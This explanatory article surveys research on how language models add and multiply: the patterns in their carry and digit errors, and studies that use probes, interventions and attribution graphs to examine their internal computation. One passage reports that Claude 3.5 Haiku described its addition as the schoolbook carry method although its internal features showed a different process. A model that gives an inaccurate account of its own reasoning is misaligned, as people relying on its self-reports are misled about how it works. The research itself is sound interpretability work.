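For *AI-rithmetic*, researchers at Google asked six models to add two numbers and write just the answer. Each model got 100 random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits, or 10,000 in all. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and most models already got a noticeable share wrong at 20 digits. Most of these errors were of two kinds.

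The first is misalignment, where the model adds digits from different columns. The correct sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched those of a sum shifted in this way by up to ten places. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002 per cent of the time.

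The second is a close carry error, in which the model carries from a column that totals 9 or fails to carry from one that totals 10. In 11 + 19 = 30, for example, the units total 10, so any answer in the twenties counts as a close carry error.

Together, the two types accounted for 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's and 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The lowest share for any model was 55.6 per cent, for Gemma 3 27B. Most of Claude's errors were close carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments.

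A misaligned answer is good evidence of computation, because the model has added digits correctly but paired them wrongly. The evidence is weaker when the shift is large. With a shift of three places, the first three digits of the misaligned sum come from one operand alone, and with a shift of six or more, all six digits could be copied. The most common shift was one place for the Gemini and Gemma models and three for Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, so a typical misaligned answer still contains three to five digits that the model had to add.

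The shift of three places probably comes from tokens that hold three digits. GPT-5 was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter token at the end. It seems to have trouble finding the right digits to add, which may also partly explain the errors Llama 2 and Mistral made in the last digit of long products.

The researchers found that models missed carries from columns totalling 10, and added false carries from columns totalling 9, much more often than they made any other carry error. This suggests that the models estimate carries. A model that added column by column and sometimes forgot a carry should forget carries from columns totalling 15 as readily as from columns totalling 10. In random sums, only 19 per cent of the columns that pass on a carry total exactly 10, so about four in five forgotten carries should come from columns with higher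 totals.

The close carry errors also look largely independent of each other. The researchers selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, which are typically about 75 digits long. If a model gets each close carry wrong independently with probability p, it gets the whole sum right with probability (1 − p)¹⁵, which is 46 per cent when p = 0.05. The position of the first carry error fitted this assumption well for Gemma 3 27B, but several other models made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry. These results may not describe answers given without reasoning, because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can reason before they answer.

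No one appears to have published the same analysis for newer frontier models, and the closest tests concern multiplication. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) measures a problem's difficulty as the total number of digits in the operands times the number of non-zero digits. This gives 64 for two four-digit numbers without zeros and 100 for two five-digit numbers. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 fell to 50 per cent accuracy at a difficulty of about 70. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes up to 100 and began to fail only at about 360, but it wrote at least ten times as much text as the other models. In the informal test *LLM Mental Math*, all three models tested (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3) got all seven products right in all five attempts, including the product of two nine-digit numbers. Researchers would need longer problems to collect enough errors from such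 models.

### Looking one column ahead

An earlier explanation of carry errors is that models look only one column ahead. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) illustrates this with 147 + 255 = 402. The tens digits add up to 9, so the first digit of the answer depends on whether the units column produces a carry. A model that looked only at the tens would have to guess between 3 and 4. In 147 + 293 = 440, the tens digits add up to 13, so they produce a carry whatever the units are.

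Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B had trouble with the first digit only when the tens digits added up to 9. Llama-3-8B, which writes three digits per token, had the same trouble with carries between tokens. Its accuracy fell sharply on sums like 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, where the first token of the answer depends on a carry that starts in the tens column and passes through the hundreds.

Baeumel and colleagues calculate that looking one column ahead would get 97.4 per cent of first digits right, and they measured between 94.6 and 98.0 per cent in Mistral and Gemma. But their calculation treats all 19 possible column sums (0 to 18) as equally likely. With random digits, a sum of 9, which requires a guess about the carry, occurs one time in ten, so accuracy would be only about 95 per cent. Always assuming no carry in those cases would raise it to 95.5 per cent.

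Three of the four measurements are above 97 per cent. If all the errors in those three occurred where the tens added up to 9, the models got 71 to 80 per cent of those cases right. They must have had some information about the units column, though not enough to be reliable.

### A noisy estimate of the carry

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose that a model estimates how much the columns to the right contribute and rounds down to get the carry. They tested Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model wrote one digit per token without any working, always using the most probable token. They stopped it at the first wrong digit, so the digits before each error they studied were all correct.

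They call the contribution from the right the carry potential:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ is the sum in the column after that, and so on. For the first digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and contributes 1.4, and the units column adds up to 11 and contributes 0.11. The carry potential is 1.51, so the carry is 1. The first digit of the sum is therefore 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6.

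In their noisy quantization model, the language model uses a slightly wrong value of the potential:

estimated carry = ⌊Φ + ε⌋

Here ε is a random error from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. If δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, the probability of a wrong carry is

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The first term covers carries that are one too small and the second covers carries that are one too large. At a potential of 1.51, the estimate has to be off by about half a carry to cause an error, but at 1.98 an error of 0.02 is enough. The table shows the error rates that the formula gives for the noise levels that Wen and colleagues fitted to sums of three, four and five numbers.

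| Carry potential | Three numbers, σ = 0.05 (per cent) | Four numbers, σ = 0.12 (per cent) | Five numbers, σ = 0.25 (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 4.6 |
| 1.90 | 2.3 | 20.2 | 34.5 |
| 1.95 | 15.9 | 33.8 | 42.1 |
| 1.98 | 34.5 | 43.4 | 46.8 |

The measured error rates had this shape, lowest midway between whole numbers and rising steeply near 1 and 2. The fit for three numbers had an R² of 0.80, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than assuming a constant error rate. It covered only digits off by one, but these made up 93 per cent of the errors at the fifth digit, the position Wen and colleagues examined most closely. Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma-3-4B gave similar curves, with R² values of about 0.7.

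One of the paper's examples shows a typical error:

651,507,672,825 + 369,229,089,834 + 294,552,136,401 = 1,315,288,899,060

The model wrote 131528 correctly, then wrote a 9 instead of an 8. The last six digits of the three numbers add up to 899,060, so the carry potential at that point was 0.899. The correct carry was 0, but the model wrote the digit that a carry of 1 would give.

The noise model also fits the earlier findings on sums of two numbers. A column total of 9 or 10 gives the next column a carry potential between 0.9 and 1.1, so noise should cause most errors on close carries. The potential's distance from 1 varies at random from one close carry to the next, which would make the errors look like independent coin flips. For three-digit sums whose tens digits add up to 9, a σ of 0.05 gives an average error rate of 27 per cent at the first digit. That is within the 20 to 29 per cent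 implied by the three higher measurements for Mistral and Gemma, although this σ comes from a different model and a harder task.

However, the formula can't hold for the last digit. The units column never receives a carry, so its potential is always 0, and the formula would give an error rate of 50 per cent. Wen and colleagues found that the first and last digits do have different error patterns from the digits between them.

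A long chain of carries isn't necessarily hard either. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested three model checkpoints (versions saved during training) on addition, sometimes with written reasoning. Accuracy was 96.8 to 100 per cent when a carry passed through every digit, but only 65.6 to 73.8 per cent when the digits suggested a long chain that did not occur. This suggests that the models have more difficulty deciding whether a carry arrives than passing it along.

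### Hidden states behind the wrong digits

Wen and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that predict a quantity from the model's hidden states, to find out what the model had computed when it made a mistake. The table shows the accuracy of the last-layer probes for the fifth digit.

| Quantity | Accuracy of the probe (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Digit the model writes | 98.81 |
| Column sum (last digit only) | 98.60 |
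| Incoming carry | 96.84 |
| Correct digit | 94.85 |
| Carry potential, rounded down | 92.08 |
| Whether the model's digit is right | 82.41 |

Another probe identified the full column sum, from 0 to 27, in 89.35 per cent of cases. The model had made an error in half of the cases tested. So when the model writes a wrong digit, it has usually added the digits in that column correctly but mishandled the carry.

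The researchers used this to correct the model's answers:

1. One probe reads the last digit of the column sum, and another estimates the carry potential.
2. A program checks whether the model's digit equals the column sum plus a plausible carry, allowing the estimated potential to be wrong by up to 0.1.
3. If it doesn't, the program replaces the digit with the one that the two probes imply.

The share of correct digits rose from 86.26 to 89.56 per cent, and the share of completely correct answers from 28.1 to 32.4 per cent. In a check without the tolerance of 0.1, giving the method the true carry raised digit accuracy from 86.7 to 96.0 per cent, while giving it the true column sum raised accuracy only to 90.5 per cent. The carry is therefore the main source of the errors.

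Wen and colleagues' conclusion that the model keeps the correct information even when it writes the wrong digit is true of only some errors. The method corrected 30 per cent of wrong digits with the tolerance and 44 per cent without it, so in most cases the probes could not recover the right digit. A probe that predicts the correct digit directly did almost as well in Qwen3-4B, at 89.13 per cent, and better in Qwen3-8B. The correction is good evidence that the model keeps some of the right information, but weaker evidence that it stores this information as a column sum and a carry potential.

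They also ran a steering test, changing a hidden state to see how the output changed. They used sums in which one column adds up to a number ending in 3 before the carry, so a carry of 1 gives the digit 4 and a carry of 2 gives 5. They subtracted the average hidden state of the carry-1 group from that of the carry-2 group to get a direction. Moving a hidden state in that direction turned a 4 into a 5, and moving it the opposite way turned a 5 into a 4.

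| Carry potential | Correct digit | Model's digit | Push needed to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.62 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 1.96 | 4 | 5 | −0.1 |
| 2.00 | 5 | 4 | 0.3 |
| 2.36 | 5 | 5 | −0.5 |

The two wrong digits changed after smaller pushes than the two right ones, as the noise model predicts. But these are only four examples, and the pushes came in the last layer, just before the model converts its hidden state into logits. At that point, moving the hidden state towards states that produce a 5 would make a 5 more likely whether or not the model represents a carry potential.

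### Confidence near a boundary

Wen and colleagues compared carry potential with error rates, not with token probabilities, so any conclusion about confidence is an inference. If a hidden state lies between those typical of 4 and 5, the two digits should have similar logits and share most of the probability. The estimator of products discussed earlier would also split its probability between neighbouring digits near a boundary. A small push changed the wrong 5 at a potential of 1.96, which suggests that the two digits' logits were close.

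However, a model with an error rate of 50 per cent does not necessarily give each answer a probability of 50 per cent. On any one sum, it could be confident in an estimate that falls on the wrong side of a whole number. Kim and No found such confidence in LLaDA-8B, but that diffusion model had often filled in digits too early, so Qwen3-4B may behave differently. Anyone with an open model could test this by plotting the probabilities of the two neighbouring digits against the carry potential.

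### Wrong digits in products

Multiplication also involves carries, but its errors do not follow the same curve. For *Close enough?*, researchers at the University of Bristol asked five small models for 16,991 products, ranging from one-digit by one-digit to three-digit by four-digit. On two-digit products, the noise model's best fit to the errors of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B had an R² of −1.74, worse than assuming a constant error rate.

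The poor fit may be due to the size of the carries. The carry potential stays below 3 in a sum of three numbers but reaches 17 in 99 × 99. If a model's estimate were always wrong by about 1 per cent, the error would be 0.01 at a potential of 1 and 0.17 at a potential of 17, so no single value of σ would fit. The result counts against a noise model with a fixed σ, but not against noisy estimates in general.

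Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers had a mean relative error of only 1.1 per cent. A frequency guess would usually be much further off. An estimate would explain such small errors, but so would a mistake in one low digit. For example, answering 2652 instead of 2632 for 47 × 56 is an error of 0.8 per cent.

Of the 3,542 wrong digits that Qwen3.5-2B wrote in the tens column, 92.7 per cent had the right parity (odd when the correct digit was odd, even when it was even). Random errors would have the right parity 44.4 per cent of the time, because four of the nine possible wrong digits do. An estimate of the product's size gives practically no information about the parity of its tens digit. Carry errors of one always change the parity, so they can account for at most 7.3 per cent of these mistakes.

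Even a model that left out the carry entirely would not produce this pattern. In two-digit products, omitting the carry from the units column makes the tens digit wrong in 58 per cent of cases, and only 45 per cent of those wrong digits have the right parity.

The parity of a product's tens digit depends on more than the parity of the operands' digits. In 47 × 56, the tens column adds up to 4 × 6 + 7 × 5 = 59, and the carry of 4 from 7 × 6 = 42 makes it 63. Whether the carry is odd or even depends on the values of the units digits, not just their parity. A process that used only the parity of the four operand digits could predict the parity of the tens digit in at most 68 per cent of products of two-digit numbers. On products of one- and two-digit numbers, 94 per cent of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong tens digits had the right parity, so the model must have used the values of the units digits even when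 its answer was wrong.

One possible explanation is that the model computes parity separately from the rest of the digit. A digit is determined by its remainders after division by 2 and by 5, so a model that had the first remainder right and the second wrong would write a wrong digit of the right parity. The network that Bai and colleagues trained to multiply represented digits with patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 units, which would make such an error possible. No one has looked for this mechanism in Qwen3.5-2B.

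The effect was strong in only one of the five models.

| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity (per cent) | Products right (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5 | 60.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9 | 50.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2 | 25.0 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 44.0 | 28.8 |

Llama and Gemma were close to chance. They also got far fewer products right, so they may have been guessing most of the digits they got wrong. But low accuracy doesn't always remove the effect. On products of two three-digit numbers, Qwen3.5-2B got only 26.5 per cent right, yet 91 per cent of its wrong hundreds digits had the right parity. Llama normally writes up to three digits per token, but separating the digits with spaces did not produce the effect.

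When Qwen3.5-2B got the last digit wrong, the digit it wrote still had the right parity 89.8 per cent of the time. This should be compared with a baseline of 79.1 per cent, which the model's general preference for even digits would give by itself, because three quarters of all products are even and the model mostly wrote even digits.

Errors in the highest columns look more like those in addition. Of the wrong digits, 64 per cent in the ten-thousands column and 85 per cent in the hundred-thousands column were off by one, although only the longest products have these columns. Unlike Wen and colleagues, the researchers let the models finish their answers after a mistake, so earlier errors may have caused some of the wrong digits in lower columns.

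Models that write out their working can make another kind of mistake, omitting a partial product like the 592 × 90 missing from the first example. Balter and colleagues gave two Qwen3-VL models extra training on written multiplication methods, which made them less accurate. In the resulting errors, the researchers found 12 omitted partial products from the smaller model and 8 from the larger, but no dropped carries.

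### Partly computed digits

A wrong digit can show that a model had narrowed down the possibilities without finding the answer. If so, its token probabilities should show how far it had narrowed them. The table gives idealized predictions of those probabilities, which none of these error studies measured.

| What the model has worked out | Expected probabilities | Probability of the correct digit | Entropy (bits) |
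|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the digit | Ten digits share the probability | 0.1 | 3.32 |
| Only its parity | Five odd or five even digits share it | 0.2 | 2.32 |
| Everything except an uncertain carry | Two neighbouring digits share it | 0.5 | 1 |
| The right sum for misaligned operands | One digit, usually wrong, has all of it | Usually 0 | 0 |

A model could therefore give the correct digit a probability of 0.2 because it has worked out the parity exactly or because it slightly favors that digit based on digit frequencies. The probabilities of the other nine digits would distinguish the two cases. In the last row, the model has done nearly all the computation but puts all its probability on a wrong digit, so high confidence can accompany real computation on the wrong problem.

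Part of an answer can also be correct when the rest is far off. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked models to count identical items in a list. Of the 47 errors that Gemini 3.7 Flash made on lists too long for it to count reliably, 32 were exactly 100 too low, and the last digit stayed correct up to the longest lists tested. The model had evidently kept track of the count but dropped a hundred. It writes out its reasoning before answering, so it may have made the mistake there.

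A model may produce its wrong answers by a different process from its right ones. Qwen3.5-2B got two thirds of the products of one- and two-digit numbers right, and it may have memorized some of those answers from its training text. The parity of its wrong digits is evidence only about the third it got wrong.

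## What experiments inside the model show

Researchers who have a model's weights can study how it reaches both right and wrong answers. In an intervention, they change the model's internal activity and measure the effect on the output, which tests what the model uses. They can also train probes, as Wen and colleagues did, but probes show only what can be read from the hidden states.

A hidden state can contain information that has no effect on the answer. Suppose a probe reads the last digit of 36 from the hidden state at the equals sign in "36 + 59 =". The model may have copied the 6 there without using it. If a researcher alters the part of the hidden state that represents the 6, and the last digit of the answer changes accordingly, the model did use it. Interventions can also mislead, because a large enough change will disrupt any network. An effect is informative if it is the specific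 one that a proposed mechanism predicts.

### Two paths to 36 + 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. The model's individual neurons are hard to interpret because they typically respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate the model's feed-forward blocks using 30 million "features", units that are mostly inactive and often have a recognizable meaning. For a given prompt, they can then graph how the active features influence each other and the answer.

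To find out what a feature does when the model adds, researchers recorded its activity at the equals sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. One feature, for example, is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The graph for 36 + 59 has two parallel paths.

| Stage | Size path | Last-digit path |
|---|---|---|
| Features for one number | It is near 57 | It ends in 9 |
| Features for both numbers | One is near 36 and the other near 60 | One ends in 6 and the other in 9 |
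| Features for the sum | It is near 92 | It ends in 5 |

The model combines the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. A person adding on paper would carry a 1 from the units to the tens, but neither path does this. The last-digit path is exact because it uses an entry of the addition table, while the size path gives only an estimate. But once the last digit is fixed, the possible sums are ten apart, so the model can get the exact answer from an estimate that is within 5 of the true sum, which here is an error of up to about 5 per cent.

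The split between the two paths affects how to read a token probability. Suppose that the size path assigns probabilities along a normal curve centred on 92, with an invented standard deviation of 5, and that the last-digit path rules out every number that doesn't end in 5. The answer 95 then gets a probability of 0.67, and 85 gets 0.30. With a standard deviation of 3, the probability of 95 rises to 0.90. In both cases the model has worked out the last digit exactly, but a reader can't tell this from the probability of 95 alone.

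The graph describes the imitation network, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude until interventions confirm it. Anthropic's researchers tested the last-digit path by suppressing the features for a number ending in 6. The model then gave 98 with high probability, which keeps the correct tens digit but has the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2, so the hypothesis predicts the kind of change better than the exact digit. The 98 result also shows that a model can assign high probability to an answer when part of the computation behind it has failed.

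The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is also active in other kinds of text, including tables of astronomical measurements and academic citations. In one citation, the model has to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* was published. The journal was founded in 1960, so the answer is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is strong evidence that the model applies a general rule for last digits, because it can hardly have stored a separate answer for every table and citation.

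An intermediate result can also raise the probability of a wrong answer. Given a line of code that compares (4 + 5) × 3 with a missing number, Claude correctly wrote 27. The features for 4 + 5 fed into the multiplication but also directly favoured 9 as the next token. Some of the probability on 9 would then come from a correct first step rather than a bad guess.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same features as before. Their explanation is that a model learns to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add through a separate process. Asking a model how it got an answer therefore can't replace examining the model itself.

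Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that the published examples are successes. The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why the model attended to particular digits. This leaves out little for 36 + 59, but finding the right digits may be much of the difficulty in multiplying long numbers.

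### Neurons that apply partial rules

Nikankin and colleagues had already found a similar mixture of partial results by studying neurons directly. They examined Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on the four basic operations, mostly with operands up to 300 and always with answers that fit in one token. Their search for the responsible parts of the model had three steps:

1. Run the model on one problem, such as 226 − 68, but replace the output of one component with its output on another, such as 21 + 17.
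2. Measure how the probabilities of the two answers, 158 and 38, change.
3. Repeat this for every attention head and feed-forward block, and then for individual neurons.

They scored each replacement by

E = ½ [(P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r)]

where r is the answer to the original problem, r′ is the answer to the other one, and P and P\* are the probabilities before and after the replacement. If a replacement halves the probability of 158 and doubles that of 38, both fractions equal 1 and so does E. The score consists entirely of token probabilities, but it uses the change that an intervention causes. That change can locate a computation, which the original probability cannot do.

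In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the operands and the operator to the last position, and feed-forward blocks in the second half of the network produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these blocks, or 1.5 per cent, are enough for most of the model's performance.

The researchers plotted the activity of each important neuron for all pairs of operands and listed the kinds of rule they saw. A neuron could respond when an operand or the result lies in some range, leaves a certain remainder, or contains certain digits. One neuron for subtraction favours results divisible by 8, and one for addition responds to operands that leave a remainder of 2 after division by 5. A program matched a neuron to a rule if the rule covered at least 60 per cent of the problems on which the neuron had its strongest effect. For each operation, 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons matched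 at least one rule.

That percentage depends on the researchers' choices, since they wrote the list of rules after looking at the neurons, and a neuron could match a rule while not responding to many of the problems the rule covers. Switching neurons off gives better evidence. When the researchers set all the neurons for one rule to zero, accuracy on problems covered by the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent. Accuracy on other problems generally fell less. For each problem in a second test, they switched off neurons whose rules applied to it. This reduced performance much more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. The models therefore use these neurons roughly as the rules describe.

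### Do more matching rules mean more confidence?

The number of partial rules that support an answer does not predict whether Llama3-8B gets it right, though the strength of their support predicts it a little. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, the problems it got wrong had more matching neurons. The neurons' total contribution to the logit of the correct answer was slightly higher on the problems it got right. The researchers did not report how the model's confidence varied with the number of rules.

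The number of rules is probably a poor guide to confidence, because the softmax compares logits, and a rule makes the answer more likely relative to its rivals only if it raises the answer's logit more than theirs. For 226 − 68, a rule that the result lies between 150 and 180 raises the logits of 158 and 168 equally, so even twenty such rules would leave the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. But a rule that adds 0.5 to the logit of 158 and nothing to that of 168 multiplies the ratio by e⁰·⁵, or about 1.65, and four such rules multiply it by about 7.4. If 158 and 168 started out equally likely, 158 would end up with 88 per cent of their combined probability.

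High confidence could therefore come from one strong rule, from several independent ones, or from many neurons that duplicate each other. Researchers can distinguish these cases by switching neurons off. Confidence should collapse if it depends on one strong rule and that rule's neurons are off, but it should fall gradually as neurons are switched off if several rules support the answer.

### Addition by rotation

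Kantamneni and Tegmark began with how a model represents numbers instead of what its neurons do. When they gave GPT-J each whole number from 0 to 360 and analysed its hidden states, they found components that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. They also found a component that grows roughly in a straight line from 0 to 99. From these they built a formula for the hidden state of a number a, using the nine functions

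a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each value of T works like a dial that shows the number as an angle. On the dial with T = 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so numbers that end in the same digit, such as 36 and 56, have the same angle. The straight-line component and a dial together trace out a helix, which is what the researchers call the whole structure.

Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. On the dial with T = 10, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. The total is 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180, and 180 degrees stands for a last digit of 5. On the dial with T = 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, so 36 is at 129.6 degrees and 59 is at 212.4. Their total of 342 degrees stands for 95. The same dial would show only 25 for 67 + 58 = 125, so the model would need the straight-line component to tell 25 from 125.

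To test whether models use this structure, the researchers ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number. They then replaced that number's hidden state with the one the formula gave for the right number, and measured how much the logit of the correct answer rose. The table compares this with inserting the real hidden state and with two other nine-component summaries. "Main directions" means the nine directions in which the hidden states vary most. Each figure is for the layer where the replacement had the largest effect.

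| Problem | Real hidden state | Helix | Main directions | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |

For addition, the helix restores 86 per cent of the full effect, more than the nine main directions, which have no built-in assumptions about numbers. This is good evidence that GPT-J uses something close to the helix when it adds. For multiplication by 1.5, the helix restores only 66 per cent, less than the main directions, so the model must use information about the number that the helix leaves out.

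Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices of the two numbers to the last position. Feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 produce the helix of the sum, and later blocks convert it into logits. With all but 1 per cent of the neurons held at their average values, the model still got 80 per cent of the problems right.

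The central step is still unexplained. The researchers could see the helices of the two numbers go in and the helix of the sum come out, but could not find how the feed-forward blocks turn one into the other. They suggest that the model uses trigonometric identities, such as

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

but they were unable to isolate that calculation. Until someone does, the evidence shows what the model starts with and what it arrives at, and a collection of partial rules could still do the work in between.

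### How far the accounts conflict

The two accounts overlap. Both studies examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. A neuron that takes its input from the dial with T = 10 responds to certain last digits, so the program that Nikankin and colleagues used could classify it as a digit rule. The dials also produce something like the two paths in Claude. If every angle were off by 10 degrees, the dial with T = 100 would be wrong by almost 3 units and give only a rough size, but the dial with T = 10 would be wrong by only 0.28 of a unit and still give the right last digit.

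The two explanations differ over how general the process is. If a model rotates numbers, a single procedure should handle all pairs of numbers, whereas a collection of rules can fail on any pair the rules don't cover. On sums of two numbers below 100, GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama3.1-8B 98.0 per cent, and all three did worse with larger numbers. None of them reliably executes an exact procedure, even on these short problems. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that rotation may be one of several methods the models use, since the helix of the sum had a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B.

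In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) studied the timing of computation in GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model from 2022, on sums such as 306 + 136. They applied the model's final matrix to the hidden state after each layer, as if the network ended there. This gave them a full set of token probabilities at every layer instead of only the last one.

On sums with results up to 520, numbers first gained noticeable probability around layer 9 of 44, but they were mostly unrelated to the correct result. At layer 28, the most probable numbers were much closer, which suggests that the model had roughly estimated the sum's size by then. The correct sum usually emerged between layers 35 and 40, and its probability rose sharply in the last layer. When both operands and the result were below 100, the correct sum appeared as early as layer 26.

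This order is consistent with the model refining an early estimate, but it doesn't show whether the model uses rules or rotation, which the researchers did not test against each other. The method can also miss information because training fits the final matrix to the last layer's hidden states, and earlier layers may represent the same number differently. Nikankin and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer of Llama3-8B and could read the correct answer about halfway through the network.

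Baeumel and colleagues also took the output of a single attention block during a subtraction and inserted it while the model was adding the same two numbers. In layer 14, this cut the probability of the correct sum by more than 30 per cent, so that block helps determine which operation the model performs. The final probability for the original problem does not show the block's role.

However, the model's accuracy was at most 12 per cent on problems with three numbers, such as 75 + 16 − 48. In 62 per cent of these problems, at most one of the three numbers ever became the top prediction after an attention block. The researchers suspect that the model had not moved enough information about the problem to the last position to solve it.

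### Reading the correct digit behind a wrong answer

Researchers usually intervene on problems that the model gets right, but they can also use probes to study its mistakes, as Sun and colleagues did with Gemma 2 2B. They first ran the model on nearly 320,000 sums of two three-digit numbers with totals below 1,000. It got 3,329 wrong, or about 1 per cent. All but one of the wrong answers had the wrong first digit, while 84 per cent had the right last digit.

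The researchers selected 800 sums, about half of which the model had got wrong, to have enough errors to study. They trained probes on 70 per cent of the sums and tested them on the rest. Each probe received only the hidden state at the equals sign, before the model had written any of the answer. One probe learned to predict the first digit the model was about to write, and another the first digit of the true sum. In the last layers, the best probes were right more than 90 per cent of the time on both tasks.

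The second result is surprising because half of the model's answers were wrong, so a probe that merely copied the model's digit would have matched the true digit only about half the time. The hidden states must therefore contain information about the correct digit that does not show up in the answer.

The form of the probe matters as well. A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the hidden state's values and rounds it to a digit, did badly. A circular probe did about as well as a small neural network with 512 hidden units. It projects the hidden state x onto a plane and converts the angle θ of the resulting point into a digit:

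θ = atan2(w₁ · x, w₂ · x)

digit = 10θ / 2π

Here w₁ and w₂ are vectors learned in training, and atan2 gives the angle of a point from its two coordinates. This probe's success is consistent with Kantamneni and Tegmark's finding that models place digits on a circle, but it doesn't show that Gemma uses the circle to add.

### Was the probe doing the addition?

A probe might also read the two operands from the hidden state and learn to add them itself, in which case it would give the correct digit even if the model had never computed it. Sun and colleagues checked this at layer 5, early in the model's processing, where probes could read each digit of the operands with 88 to 100 per cent accuracy. If the probes were doing the addition, they should have predicted the true sum accurately almost as soon as the operands were readable. But they did so only in much later layers, which suggests that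 they depend on computation the model does in between.

The check doesn't rule out that the probe computes part of the answer itself. A later layer might contain the sum of the hundreds digits and a rough estimate of the carry, and the probe could learn to combine the two. The researchers consider it more plausible that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the result than that the model holds a clean copy of the correct answer and fails to write it. Wen and colleagues' probes support this view, since they could correct only a minority of the wrong digits in longer sums.

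### Detecting errors

Sun and colleagues combined the two kinds of probe into an error detector, which predicts a mistake when the digit the model is about to write differs from the digit the other probe gives. They also trained classifiers to predict mistakes directly. Most versions were right more than 90 per cent of the time, and some came close to 95 per cent.

These figures apply to a set in which half the answers are wrong. In ordinary use, Gemma gets only about 1 per cent of such sums wrong. If a detector catches 90 per cent of errors and wrongly flags 10 per cent of correct answers, then in 10,000 sums it would flag about 94 errors and 990 correct answers, so only one flag in twelve would mark a real error. The detectors would have little practical use on sums this easy.

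The detectors that Sun and colleagues trained on plain sums transferred fairly well to harder settings. On the written steps of word problems that need only addition, again with about half of the steps wrong, they were around 85 per cent accurate. When the model could write its working freely, the best detector was 72 per cent accurate. Results for subtraction, for sums of numbers with up to five digits, and for Microsoft's Phi-3 were similar to the original ones.

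A further experiment found that detecting errors from the hidden states did little to help the model correct them. The best detector flagged 200 of 685 steps in the word problems, and 178 of those were wrong. The researchers then told the model that the flagged step looked wrong and had it try again. With the most successful wordings, it corrected 21 of the 178 errors (11.8 per cent). The model evidently could not readily use the information in the form in which the outside classifier found it.

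Sun and colleagues did not compare their detectors with the simplest alternative, which is to flag answers whose first digit has a low token probability. The comparison matters because the model computes its token probabilities from the same final hidden state that the probes read. If wrong digits usually had low probabilities, token probabilities alone might be enough to achieve most of the detectors' success. The probe for the correct digit would still add information, because it can indicate which digit the answer should have had. But these results don't show how much better a probe is than token probabilities at detecting wrong answers.

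### From short sums to long products

Nearly all this evidence comes from problems with a one-token answer or, in Gemma's case, from the first digit of a short sum. The claims about 592 × 392 concern models that write one digit at a time. Nikankin and colleagues warn that such models might use different methods, and Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that these models would need extra steps to combine the digits of each number.

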